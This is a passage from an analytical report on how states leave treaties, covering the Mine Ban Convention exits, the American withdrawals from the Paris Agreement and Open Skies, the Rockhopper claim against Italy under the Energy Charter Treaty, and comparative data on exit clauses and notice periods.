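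Mikkonen said that Finland will lay no live mines in peacetime and will train with harmless ones. Campaigners are still trying to stop Finland and Poland from buying mines. Perttula (2026), in *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat*, describes a letter the campaigners sent that October to the UN Secretary-General, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers.

### Ukraine, which could not leave

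Ukraine, a party since 2006, still held more than three million mines that it should have destroyed by 2010. On 29 June 2025, two days after the Baltic states gave notice, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on leaving the convention. Ukraine could have given notice, but under Article 20 it would have remained bound until the war ended. In July it instead told the United Nations that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the convention.

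Global Rift reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that Russia had used anti-personnel mines extensively since 2014, and that their mass use since 2022 had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The military complaint is understandable, but the legal case is weak. Russia and the United States had each justified suspending a nuclear treaty partly by accusing the other of a breach. Ukraine could not do that, because Russia had never joined the convention and so could not breach it.

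The remaining ground is a fundamental change of circumstances, which applies only if the parties did not foresee the change. The drafters of the mine ban clearly foresaw war, since they banned mines "under any circumstances" and wrote a rule about parties engaged in armed conflict. Ukraine could argue that nobody in 1997 expected an invasion of this size, but the court that ruled against Hungary that year made such arguments hard to win.

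The other parties rejected the suspension at the Geneva meeting, which Ukraine did not attend. In their final report, they affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations", and called on Ukraine to engage further with them. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025), from the research arm of the campaign against mines, called the attempt unlawful. Canada, the United Nations and legal experts also said that the convention did not allow suspension.

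Their objections made little practical difference. The United States had announced in November 2024 that it would send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, which parties to the convention may not acquire. UN News (2025) reports signs that Ukraine used mines in 2024 and 2025, including some apparently dropped by drones. The campaign's next annual report again found that Ukraine was using them, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The suspension therefore seems to have given Ukraine a public justification for what it was already doing.

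The wartime rule stopped Ukraine from leaving lawfully, so if Ukraine gives up its claim to have suspended the convention, the ban will bind it again without a new accession. But the rule also gives a state that fears an invasion a good reason to leave early. If Russia had attacked Estonia in the autumn of 2025 and the fighting had lasted past 27 December, Estonia would have been bound by the ban for the rest of the war. Whether or not this influenced the five governments, they would have been too late if they had waited until the danger was certain. A clause that delayed withdrawal but still let it take effect during a war would have put less pressure on them to leave in peacetime.

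### Are the mines worth it?

Anti-personnel mines stop soldiers from clearing a path on foot through a field of anti-tank mines. They also slow infantry attacks, which matters in Ukraine, where small groups of soldiers often attack on foot. Dense Russian minefields of both kinds helped to stop Ukraine's offensive in 2023. Mikkonen said Finland left the convention partly because of what it learned from Ukrainians about the types of mine and their effects. Finland's border with Russia, at about 1,340 kilometres, is far too long to guard everywhere with troops.

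Defenders of the ban doubt that the military gain is large. A 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross examined 26 conflicts and found none in which anti-personnel mines by themselves had played a major part in the outcome. The departing states could also have kept using anti-tank mines, remotely triggered devices, artillery and drones without leaving the convention. These are fair objections to the claim that the states needed anti-personnel mines, but weaker evidence that the mines are useless. Few weapons decide a war by themselves, and an outnumbered army has reason to want even a modest delay to an attack.

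The harm to civilians is much better documented. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians. Myanmar and Syria accounted for half of the casualties. Those figures come from wars in which armies and militias often laid mines without recording where, whereas Finland says it will know where its mines are and can clear them afterwards. That would be harder if drones dropped the mines than if engineers buried them by hand, and it would also be hard if the army had to retreat.

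The other main argument for staying is that humanitarian law exists for times when a state fears attack. *Mine Ban Convention*, by the British mine-clearance charity MAG, makes this argument while acknowledging that such a state has "no easy choices". If states leave whenever war looks likely, the ban will bind only those who have no use for mines. The argument has force as a criticism of the five governments' policy, but it fails as a legal objection because the drafters blocked withdrawal once an armed conflict had begun and allowed it for states that were merely in danger.

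In *Relvastuskontrollilepingutest lahkumine rahvusvahelises õiguses*, a law thesis from the University of Tartu in Estonia, Pihlak (2026) observes that states accept limits on a weapon only when their military leaders judge that the limits will not harm their security. Russia was outside the convention when all five neighbours joined. They left because they had come to believe a Russian attack was much more likely.

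### Who followed, and who did not

Campaigners called the five departures the first reversals by any member and warned of a slippery slope, according to Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban*. But the five countries hardly followed one another. Four defence ministers acted on the same day, and Finland, which announced its decision two weeks later, had already been studying the question in 2024. All five faced the same threat, planned their defence together through NATO, and shared the criticism by leaving together.

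Eight parties to the convention had a land border with Russia at the start of 2025. Five have left, and Ukraine claims to have suspended the convention's operation. Belarus, Russia's ally, and Norway have stayed. Norway belongs to NATO and could have made the same case as Finland, but its government said it regretted Finland's decision and would keep to the ban. Norway had hosted the final negotiations in Oslo and had long campaigned against mines. A border with Russia was therefore a strong reason to leave, but a government strongly committed to the convention could still decide to stay.

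The cluster munitions convention had even less scope for a regional exodus. The other four states had never joined it, so Lithuania's closest neighbours had nothing to leave. (Prime Minister Donald Tusk nevertheless said in March 2025 that Poland was considering withdrawal from it, as Liang (2025), in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, reports.)

The United States, which is not a party to the convention, also loosened its policy on 2 December 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled limits set in 2022 on where it could use anti-personnel mines. Abramson describes this as another blow to the convention, but successive presidents had already loosened and tightened the policy, so the change is poor evidence that the European exits influenced other countries.

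No state beyond these five had left the convention by late November 2026. Lebanon joined in May 2026, which brought the number of parties back up to 162. It did so in "the midst of a crisis", according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

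## Paris, Open Skies and the Energy Charter: slow exits and the way back

A state that joins the Mine Ban Convention can give notice of withdrawal the next day, and once it has left, it has no further obligations under the convention. Few arms control treaties are stricter. By contrast, a new member of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change must wait three years before giving notice, and the 1994 Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investors for twenty years after a state leaves. The Open Skies Treaty, whose members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, has neither kind of rule. The United States left it two months before a president who had condemned the exit took office, and lawyers argued about how he could rejoin.

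| Treaty | Lock-in period | Notice period | Duties after exit | How a former member returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Three years | One year | None | Files a document and waits 30 days |
| UN climate convention (1992) | Three years | One year | None | Files a document and waits 90 days |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | None | Six months | None | Needs the members' unanimous consent |
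| Energy Charter Treaty (1994) | Five years | One year | Protects existing investments for 20 years | Needs terms that the members' conference approves |

### A lock-in that outlasted one presidential term

The Paris Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, four days before the United States elected Donald Trump. On 1 June 2017, Trump announced that the country would leave the agreement and immediately stop carrying it out. Two weeks later, the UN climate secretariat explained the withdrawal procedure in UNFCCC's *On the Possibility to Withdraw from the Paris Agreement* (2017). Under Article 28, a party may give notice only once the agreement has been in force for that party for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice is received. The United States could therefore formally leave no earlier than 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election.

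Trump's administration gave notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in November 2019, on the first day it could, and the United States left on schedule a year later. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, eleven weeks too late to revoke the notice, and applied to rejoin that day. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the United States became a party again on 19 February, after 107 days outside the agreement.

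The lock-in kept the United States in the agreement for almost all of Trump's first term, but it did not preserve American climate policy. Each party sets its own emissions target, and the agreement has no penalty for missing it, so Trump could drop the policies and remain a member. The delay did protect the agreement while it was new. American diplomats still took part in the 2018 talks that settled most of its detailed rules, and other governments never had to decide how to respond to a departure in the first year or two. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher on climate negotiations, told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) that an American exit from the climate treaties ten years earlier "would have been a serious threat", but that it no longer was.

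Trump could also have left faster by withdrawing from the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, because a state that leaves the convention automatically leaves the Paris Agreement too. A lock-in in a new agreement therefore does little if members can leave through an older treaty. The convention also has a three-year lock-in, but for the United States it had ended in the 1990s. If Trump had given notice under the convention in June 2017, the country would have been out of both treaties by the summer of 2018.

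### The second exit

When the United States rejoined in February 2021, a new three-year lock-in began, which ended eleven months before Trump returned to office. Trump announced the second exit on 20 January 2025, the United Nations received written notice a week later, and the United States left on 27 January 2026, according to E&E News' *So long, Paris* (2026). This exit took twelve months from the announcement, compared with 41 months for the first.

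The lock-in worked in 2017 because the agreement happened to enter into force just before a hostile president was elected. It had expired by 2025, and even a four-year lock-in would have delayed Trump's second notice by only about three weeks. A rule that counts from the day a state joins protects a treaty only against governments that come to power soon afterwards. The one-year notice period applies to every government, but a president who gives notice in his first week will still be in office when it ends.

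This time Trump also ordered the United States to leave the climate convention, along with 65 other international bodies, on 7 January 2026. The United Nations received the formal notice on 27 February and the exit takes effect a year later, according to E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026), though no state has left the convention before.

The decision changes little day to day. The United States had already stopped reporting its emissions and paying its contributions, and it sent no delegation to the 2025 climate summit. Paul Watkinson, a former French negotiator, told Carbon Brief that the country had in some ways "already suspended its participation".

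Leaving the convention would slow a later return to the Paris Agreement, because only members of the convention may join the agreement. In 2021 Biden rejoined the agreement by submitting one document and waiting 30 days. A president who took office in January 2029 would first have to rejoin the convention, which takes 90 days, and then the agreement, which takes another 30. The country would be back in both by late May.

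That timetable depends on the Senate not having to vote. President Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on his own authority, partly because it elaborated a convention that the Senate had already approved. The Senate approved that convention unanimously in 1992, but nobody expects two-thirds of senators to support it now. When the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, lawyers argued over whether a president could rely on an old Senate vote.

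### The 120 days that Congress did not get

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the exit from Open Skies on 21 May 2020 and gave notice the next day. He blamed Russian violations, including a limit on the length of flights over Kaliningrad. In a statement reprinted by the European Leadership Network (2020), he said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. Six months' notice meant the exit would take effect on 22 November, after the presidential election but before the inauguration.

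In 2019 Congress had required the administration to inform several congressional committees at least 120 days before notifying the other parties, which should have prevented an exit on that timetable. The administration told the committees that leaving was in the national interest and that it had consulted the other parties, but it did not wait 120 days. If Pompeo had informed Congress on 21 May and waited, he could have given notice no earlier than 18 September, and the United States would have remained a party until 18 March 2021. Biden, who took office eight weeks before that date, could have revoked the notice. The Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021) notes that some members of Congress objected for this reason.

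The U.S. Department of Justice's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) supported the position Trump had taken in his signing statement and called the waiting period unconstitutional. It is dated 22 September 2020, four months after the withdrawal notice it defended. No court ruled on the matter.

Both the Paris lock-in and the 120-day rule were meant to slow an exit, but only the lock-in did. Because the lock-in was part of the treaty, other governments and the United Nations would have treated an early notice as having no effect. The 120-day rule was part of American law, so the other parties to Open Skies, who had received a properly signed notice, had no reason to ask whether Pompeo had first notified the required congressional committees.

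As a check on withdrawal, Open Skies required its members to hold a conference after any notice of withdrawal to consider the effects. The American and British drafts of 1962 would have required a similar conference for the nuclear test ban. The Open Skies members held their conference in July 2020, but the United States still left the treaty.

### Could Biden undo it?

Two days after the exit, the Georgetown law professor David Koplow examined ways for the United States to rejoin the treaty in a guest post that Krepon (2020) published as *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*. Stephen Rademaker, assistant secretary of state for arms control under President George W. Bush, was much more sceptical. In his January 2021 piece *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?*, Rademaker (2021) found fault with every route that avoided a new two-thirds vote in the Senate.

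The boldest proposal was to keep the exit from ever taking effect. Peter Jones, a Canadian scholar and former diplomat, made it in the European Leadership Network's *Open Skies* (2020). Negotiators close to a deal sometimes "stop the clock" just before a deadline. Jones suggested that the other members do the same on 21 November, pause all treaty business for two months, and let Biden cancel the notice after his inauguration. Koplow found the idea appealing but admitted that it had no precedent and that the other members showed little interest. Rademaker answered that stopping the clock normally lasts hours or days, and that the members would be conspiring to break the treaty to save it. His objection seems right, because a departing state could not be sure when its own obligations end if members could ignore the date on which its exit takes effect.

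Biden could also have declared the notice void because it broke the 120-day rule. Koplow thought that the rule weakened Trump's constitutional position and that the outcome of a court case would have been hard to predict. But a win in an American court would not have settled the matter for the other parties. Rademaker pointed out that they would see such a declaration as no different from a letter saying that the United States had changed its mind after leaving. The declaration would also have required Biden's own lawyers to accept that Congress can restrict a president's power to leave treaties, which few administrations would want to concede.

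Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, offered a more promising theory. The Senate consented to the Open Skies Treaty on 6 August 1993 in a resolution that had no expiry date and did not limit the president to using it once. Galbraith argues that such consent ordinarily remains valid after a president withdraws, so a later president can ratify the treaty again without a new vote. Supporters note that presidents have sometimes waited years to act on the Senate's consent. For example, the Senate approved the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations in 1965, and President Richard Nixon ratified it in 1972.

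Rademaker replied that until then nobody had thought of these resolutions as reusable. If they were, a president could revive the defence treaty with Taiwan that Carter had ended, and commit the United States to a possible war with China without asking anyone. Galbraith's supporters answer that Congress implicitly cancelled its consent to the Taiwan treaty in 1979 by passing a law written on the assumption that there was no treaty. Rademaker objected that the president would then decide which old resolutions Congress had implicitly cancelled. He added that the Senate uses the same wording to confirm cabinet members, yet nobody thinks a president can reappoint a former defence secretary without a new vote.

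The Taiwan example shows that the theory could have alarming results, but the theory may still be a correct reading of the resolutions. The Senate could prevent such results in future by writing an expiry date into its consent. The question remains open for old treaties, and it has mattered more since the United States gave notice of withdrawal from the climate convention. Oona Hathaway of Yale told Carbon Brief that there was a "very strong case" for rejoining without a Senate vote, and Sue Biniaz, who helped to draft the Paris Agreement, found Galbraith's argument persuasive. Michael Gerrard of Columbia pointed out that no court had tested the theory. Depledge thought the Senate would have to vote, and so saw "no way back".

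Hathaway's precedents are the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, both of which the United States left and later rejoined without asking Congress again. These precedents help less than they seem to, because the United States had joined both under ordinary legislation, which stays in force until Congress repeals it. The lawyers disagree about whether a Senate resolution on a treaty works the same way.

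Rademaker considered one route constitutional. Congress could pass a law authorising the president to rejoin, as it had authorised a 1972 agreement limiting Soviet and American missiles. The law would have needed a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate instead of 67. He expected senators to resist because it would give the House a share in a power that belongs to the Senate.

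Besides these questions of American law, Open Skies had an obstacle to rejoining that the climate treaties lack. Its commission admits new members only by unanimous decision, according to Open Nuclear Network's *An Open Question* (2022), so any member, including Russia, could probably have blocked an American return or attached conditions to it.

### Why the United States stayed out

Russia wanted the United States to rejoin the treaty. After the American exit, Russia could no longer fly over the United States, while America's allies could still fly over Russia and might share their photographs with Washington. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to pass on the data and to keep allowing flights over American bases in Europe. Several refused, and in January 2021 Russia began its own withdrawal. That April, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would reconsider if the United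 States returned but "cannot wait indefinitely", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Puts Open Skies Withdrawal Process Into Motion*.

Biden condemned the Open Skies exit when Pompeo announced it, and he ordered a review once in office. On 31 March 2021, with the review still under way, the State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty Russia was violating "would send the wrong message". It conceded in the same note that these violations were less serious than the breach of the INF Treaty. That spring, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Open Skies Aircraft Destined for Scrapyard* reported that the American observation planes were about to be scrapped.

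On 27 May, Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman informed Russia that the United States would not rejoin the Open Skies Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Will Not Rejoin Open Skies Treaty* (2021) gives the official reason as Russia's "failure to take any actions to return to compliance". President Vladimir Putin signed the law withdrawing Russia from the treaty soon afterwards, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (2021) reports, and Russia left on 18 December.

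The United States had tolerated the same Russian violations for years as a member of Open Skies. If Trump had waited the 120 days, Biden would probably have revoked the notice, because that would only have continued an existing policy. Rejoining required a new decision in Russia's favour, while Republicans objected and the aircraft were due to be scrapped. The legal theories about Senate consent were never used. Biden had no such difficulty rejoining the Paris Agreement, because he needed no one's approval and was not rewarding an adversary.

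### Italy's exit and Rockhopper's claim

The Energy Charter Treaty slows exit in a different way, by protecting investments made before a state leaves for another twenty years after its exit (Article 47(3)). The treaty was originally meant to encourage investment in energy by assuring foreign companies that governments would treat them fairly. If a government breaks that promise, the company can claim compensation through arbitration, usually before three private arbitrators.

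Italy gave notice of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty on 31 December 2014 and left on 1 January 2016, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *The Energy Charter Treaty*. In August 2014 a British company, Rockhopper, had bought the firm that hoped to produce oil from the Ombrina Mare field, off Italy's Adriatic coast. Italy had banned new drilling within 12 miles of the coast in 2010, but then exempted pending applications, including the one for Ombrina Mare. After public protests, it removed the exemption at the end of 2015. It refused Rockhopper's application in late January 2016, about four weeks after leaving the treaty.

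Rockhopper brought its claim in April 2017. The *Case note* from Ciarb, a professional body for arbitrators, explains that the company could do so only because of the survival clause, which protected its investment until 2036. The tribunal did not discuss the clause directly. Italy argued mainly that EU law barred such claims between EU members, which then included Britain. The tribunal rejected this argument and, in August 2022, ordered Italy to pay about €190 million plus interest for unlawfully expropriating the company.

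Italy never had to pay that award, because a review committee annulled it on 2 June 2025. Climate Case Chart's *Rockhopper v. Italy* records the reason, which was that one of the arbitrators, Charles Poncet, had not told the parties that Italy once prosecuted him, as he was required to do. The annulment had nothing to do with energy or the survival clause. Rockhopper had insured itself against annulment and is to receive €31 million, according to IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026). It then filed the claim again, so the dispute has started over almost eleven years after Italy left the treaty. IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission* reports that Meg Kinnear, a former head of the World Bank's arbitration centre, will chair the new panel.

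The survival clause has not stopped other governments from leaving the Energy Charter Treaty. France, Germany and Poland left in December 2023, and the European Union followed in June 2025. Iceland, Ireland, Romania, Bulgaria, Moldova and Sweden gave notice between March and October 2026. If anything, the clause gives a dissatisfied government a reason to leave sooner, because the twenty years of protection begin only when it leaves and cover every investment made before then. Sweden, which gave notice on 6 October 2026, will be open to claims until October 2047.

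The survival clause is powerful because the investors it protects can enforce it themselves. Rockhopper could sue Italy without the British government's help, and Italy could not dismiss the arbitrators. The European Union proposed a kind of survival clause for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a state that left would remain under inspection, and some draft agreements on AI include similar clauses. But if a former member refused to admit inspectors, other governments could only protest, impose sanctions or threaten force.

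### Switching the clause off

EU governments have tried to cancel the survival clause among themselves. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the treaty's arbitration article does not apply when an investor from one EU country sues another EU country, but arbitrators kept accepting such cases. On 18 February 2026, the EU and all its members except Hungary signed an agreement in which they declared that the article "cannot and never could" support these claims and that the survival clause "does not produce legal effects in intra-EU relations".

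The text, attached to the European Union's *Decision (EU) 2025/1904 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), presents all this as an interpretation of the treaty, not a change to it. The practical reason is that a change would imply that the clause had been valid until 2026, and investors could argue that they already had rights under it. An interpretation can be presented as applying from the beginning, and so as covering states such as Italy that left years ago.

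The governments' agreement may well not persuade arbitrators. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas says in *The EU reinforces its position against intra-EU arbitration under the ECT* (2026) that tribunals have so far "overwhelmingly" decided against the EU's reading of the ECT. The Rockhopper tribunal rejected a similar declaration from 2019. The agreement carries more weight than a declaration because it is a binding treaty, but the states being sued wrote it, some of them while cases against them were pending. Courts outside the EU can still enforce awards against a state's property in their own countries.

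The agreement entered into force on 25 June 2026. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), only Sweden, Germany, France and Bulgaria had ratified it by early September. Italy had signed but not ratified. The agreement does not affect the rights of investors from outside the EU. *Fresh wave of countries abandons Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), by the climate campaign network CAN Europe, urges governments to neutralise the clause altogether. That would need the consent of countries such as Britain, which has left both the EU and the treaty but whose companies, including Rockhopper, still benefit from the clause.

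## How common exit is and what the cases share

Governments seldom leave treaties with many members. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* compiles the ratifications and withdrawals that the United Nations recorded for such treaties from 1945 to 2010. States ratified 2,579 treaties a total of 74,255 times, and a state withdrew while the other members stayed in 572 times, or about 0.8 exits for every 100 ratifications. The main American-Russian arms control treaties have fared much worse, but they are not in these figures because they had only two parties.

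### Two counts of treaty exits

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) found a much higher rate, with 1,547 exits and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or nearly five exits for every 100 ratifications.

The difference comes mostly from definitions. Schmidt also started with a large number of withdrawals, 1,430, but removed those that states had coordinated, either by ending an old treaty together or by leaving it to join its replacement. For example, a state that ratifies the International Labour Organization's convention on the minimum working age automatically leaves several older agreements. Helfer kept such exits in his total. Schmidt also counted more kinds of acts as ratifications, such as a new state taking over its predecessor's treaties, and covered six more years.

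Schmidt's lower figure better measures how often states abandon their partners, since a state that swaps an old treaty for a new one is still cooperating. Helfer's figures are more useful for showing how routine the procedure is. From 1975 to 2004, a state left some multilateral treaty about once every ten days. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent, had ever lost a member this way, so the exits were concentrated in a few agreements. Older treaties had lost members more often, and many of the exits were routine administrative steps by foreign ministries.

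Most treaties contain terms for leaving. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found an exit clause in 60 per cent of 142 agreements. According to Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, they also found that human rights agreements almost always had one and that notice periods were most often twelve or six months. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, later found withdrawal clauses in 70 per cent of a larger sample and escape clauses in 19 per cent. Escape clauses let a party suspend some obligations for a time without leaving. Thirteen agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

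Koremenos and Nau also found longer notice periods in treaties where each party would gain by cheating while the others complied. Arms control treaties fit that description, yet most of those with the supreme-interests clause require only three or six months' notice. The negotiators who set this pattern in 1963 paid more attention to leaving quickly than to responding to another party's exit.

One state's exit may make others more likely. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, restate their earlier finding that such contagion is among the main causes of withdrawal from international organizations. Another main cause is a growing gap between what a state wants and what the other members want. They also find that losing one member does not usually endanger an organization, but losing a larger share of its members does. The League of Nations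 had 58 members at its height and 23 when it dissolved in 1946.

Contagion, in which one state's exit prompts others, is hard to tell apart from a shared cause. The five exits from the Mine Ban Convention would look like contagion in a dataset, although all five states were responding to Russia.

### Why the averages mislead for arms control

Security treaties made up almost a tenth of the treaties in Schmidt's data but accounted for only 9 of the 222 first exits. A first exit is the earliest departure from a given treaty by a state acting alone. Governments may be especially reluctant to leave security treaties. They may also stop complying without sending a notice, which Schmidt's data do not capture.

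Both datasets exclude two-party treaties, so the ABM and INF withdrawals appear in neither. Six agreements limiting American and Russian nuclear missiles or missile defences have entered into force since 1972, and all six have ended. The United States withdrew from two, three expired, and one was replaced by a successor. Six is a small number, but this record is more relevant than the 0.8 per cent for a government considering a treaty with one powerful rival.

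An average also gives every exit the same weight, even though their consequences differ. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has had one disputed departure from a membership of 191 in more than fifty years, or about 0.5 exits per 100 members, which is somewhat below Schmidt's overall rate. That departure led to a new nuclear-armed state, while Panama's exit from the International Grains Council had much smaller consequences.

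No state has left the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention or the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, even though both contain the supreme-interests clause and require only about three months' notice. These weapons are less useful to most armies than nuclear weapons or land mines, and a government that left would signal an interest in weapons widely considered abhorrent. A state that left the chemical convention would also face restrictions on trading certain chemicals with its members.

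But governments have broken both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention without leaving them. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the biological convention, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining the chemical convention in 2013. The biological convention has no inspectors, so a government that wants such weapons has little reason to give notice of withdrawal. When nobody leaves a treaty, the reason may be that members can break it at little risk.

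### Why states accept exit clauses

An exit clause works as insurance, because governments negotiating a treaty do not know how their needwill change or whether the other parties will behave as they expect. If they can easily leave a treaty that turns out badly, more of them will join, and they may agree to stricter limits than they would accept permanently. Helfer adds that strict exit terms discourage governments that are not serious about complying from joining, while loose terms let members leave when they would otherwise violate the treaty repeatedly.

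*Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, presents a simple model of an organization with a powerful core and a weaker group of members. The weaker group gains an amount θ from the original agreement. The core can later change the rules to transfer an amount *x* from the weaker group to itself, leaving that group with θ − *x*. If *x* is larger than θ, the weaker group would have been better off never joining. A government that foresees this will refuse to join if it cannot leave. If the weaker group can leave freely, it will do so once *x* exceeds θ, so the core has a reason to keep *x* below θ.

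In the model, the clause protects the weaker members without anyone using it or even threatening to, so a low rate of exit does not prove that exit clauses are unimportant. Daßler and colleagues tested the idea on organizations created between 1945 and 2014. As the model predicts, exit clauses were more common where members could be outvoted than where every member had a veto.

The NPT's exit clause gave Italy and West Germany similar insurance, in their case against the end of NATO. But the right to leave also makes a treaty less reliable for the other members. A member that expects its partners to leave has less reason to spend money on complying or to depend on the treaty. Depending on an arms control treaty can mean destroying weapons that would take years to replace. Finland and Poland each destroyed about a million mines, and a state that doubted its neighbours' commitment would have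 been tempted to keep some.

Negotiators adjust exit terms to their treaty partner. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, coded the exit clauses of 2,536 bilateral investment treaties, which protect companies from one country when they invest in another. They calculated how many years each treaty would remain binding if a party gave notice the day after ratifying it. When the country exporting capital was a democracy, that period was longer if its partner was less democratic, presumably because the exporter trusted such partners less. They found no such pattern when the exporter was an autocracy.

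A strict withdrawal clause also binds the government that asked for it. Germany, for example, faced a costly claim under an investment treaty over its decision to phase out nuclear power. The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other far less than most investment treaty partners do, but chose notice periods of three to six months in their nuclear treaties. Each evidently valued its own freedom to leave more than a longer warning of the other's exit.

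### How easy should leaving be?

The best historical argument for easy exit is that forbidding it often fails. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 although the UN Charter has no exit clause. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland had left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union and its allies had left the World Health Organization. Neither organization provided for withdrawal at the time. According to Helfer, all of these states returned within a few years and accepted the fiction that they had only stopped taking part. Some paid part of the dues they had missed. The fiction may have made it easier for them to return.

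A government that gives notice of a lawful exit also tells the other parties when it will stop complying, which it would hide if it cheated. Supporters of easy exit therefore see it as a way to turn some secret violations into open departures.

The INF Treaty is an awkward case for the argument that a right to leave replaces cheating, because Russia had that right and apparently chose to cheat instead. A government leaves instead of cheating only when it expects to be caught or does not mind its rivals also being free of the treaty's limits.

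Opponents of easy exit can point to the League of Nations, where Germany, Italy and Japan used their right to withdraw and so escaped even the mild penalties that the League tried to impose. A credible threat to leave can also win concessions from members that want to preserve a treaty. North Korea got direct talks with the United States within three months of giving notice of withdrawal in 1993.

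Leaving a treaty does seem to harm a state's diplomacy. Schmidt compared members of a treaty that a state had left with similar states outside it. In the seven years from the exit, the members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer treaties that the departing state already belonged to, relative to the outsiders. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 29 fewer ratifications than the 368 Schmidt would have expected. Outsiders did not change their behaviour, which suggests that the harm came from broken relationships rather than a general reputation for unreliability. The effect was larger when a major power left.

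In 1966 France left the agreement governing allied troops on its soil, and President Charles de Gaulle told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that American forces must leave. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France for several years afterward, but the rate had recovered by 1972.

A penalty of this size might discourage a government from leaving a minor treaty, but it would do little to stop one that wanted missile defences or a nuclear weapon. The estimate for arms control is also very uncertain because the data include only nine first exits from security treaties.

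The case for easy exit is strongest when a treaty's members can quickly regain what they gave up. If compliance means destroying weapons or dispersing a skilled workforce, the parties need enough warning to rebuild, and a short notice period mainly benefits whichever party prepares first.

### Ten cases compared

The table includes two cases in which a government stopped observing limits without withdrawing from a treaty: the 1961 end of the nuclear testing pause and Russia's suspension of New START. For these, "exit" means the date the government stopped observing the limits.

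| Agreement and departing state | Notice required | Main stated reason | First announcement to exit | Exit to restricted activity | Who followed | Any return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, Japan | Two years | Unequal limits | 24 months | 10 months to start the *Yamato* | Treaty ended for all five | No |
| Nuclear testing pause, Soviet Union | None | French tests and Berlin | 2 days | Same day | United States, within two weeks | Partial ban in 1963 |
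| ABM Treaty, United States | Six months | Missile and terrorist threats from others | 6 months | 2 days to break ground; 25 months to install an interceptor | Treaty ended; Russia renounced START II | No |
| INF Treaty, United States | Six months | Russian violation | 9 months | 16 days to test; over 4 years to deploy abroad | Russia suspended at once; treaty ended | No |
| New START, Russia (suspension) | Three months to withdraw; no suspension clause | American policy on Ukraine and alleged breach | 1 week | Data stopped at once; no large breach of limits found | United States withheld data | No; expired |
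| NPT, North Korea | Three months | Military exercise and biased inspectors | 10 years from first notice; 1 day or 3 months from second | Weeks to restart reactor; about 3½ years to test | Nobody | No |
| Mine Ban Convention, five states | Six months | Threat from Russia and Belarus | 9 to 11 months | Finland plans production by 2028 | Five left together; Ukraine claimed suspension | No |
| Paris Agreement, United States (first exit) | One year, after a three-year lock-in | Economic burden | 41 months | Policy changed before exit | Nobody | Yes, after 107 days; left again in 2026 |
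| Open Skies Treaty, United States | Six months | Russian violations | 6 months | Could refuse flights at once | Russia, a year later | No |
| Energy Charter Treaty, Italy | One year | None required | 12 months | 4 weeks to refuse a drilling permit | France, Germany, Poland, the EU and others | No |

States in the table rarely returned after leaving an agreement. But *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026) counts 488 exits from international organizations since 1914 and finds that they were often temporary. An organization usually keeps meeting after a member leaves, so the member has something to return to. Five of the ten agreements in the table no longer exist, and the departing states had often acquired, or planned to acquire, what the agreement barred them from having.

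The table includes only governments that left a treaty or stopped complying. It can disprove a claim that all exits have a certain cause, but it cannot show how often that cause leads to exit without an equally close study of the treaties that survived.

### Do notice periods delay exit?

Notice periods reliably delay the end of membership. Schmidt found that only 2 of the 222 first exits broke the treaty's notice terms. In 2003 Britain gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees, and China gave no notice instead of the required six months when it left the International Rice Commission. The true number of violations may be higher, since a government that ignores the rules may not register its departure. In the table, Japan waited its full two years, and the United States waited out the notice periods of four treaties.

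The clearest contrary case is the INF Treaty. The United States remained a party for the full six-month notice period, but both sides suspended the ban on the first day.

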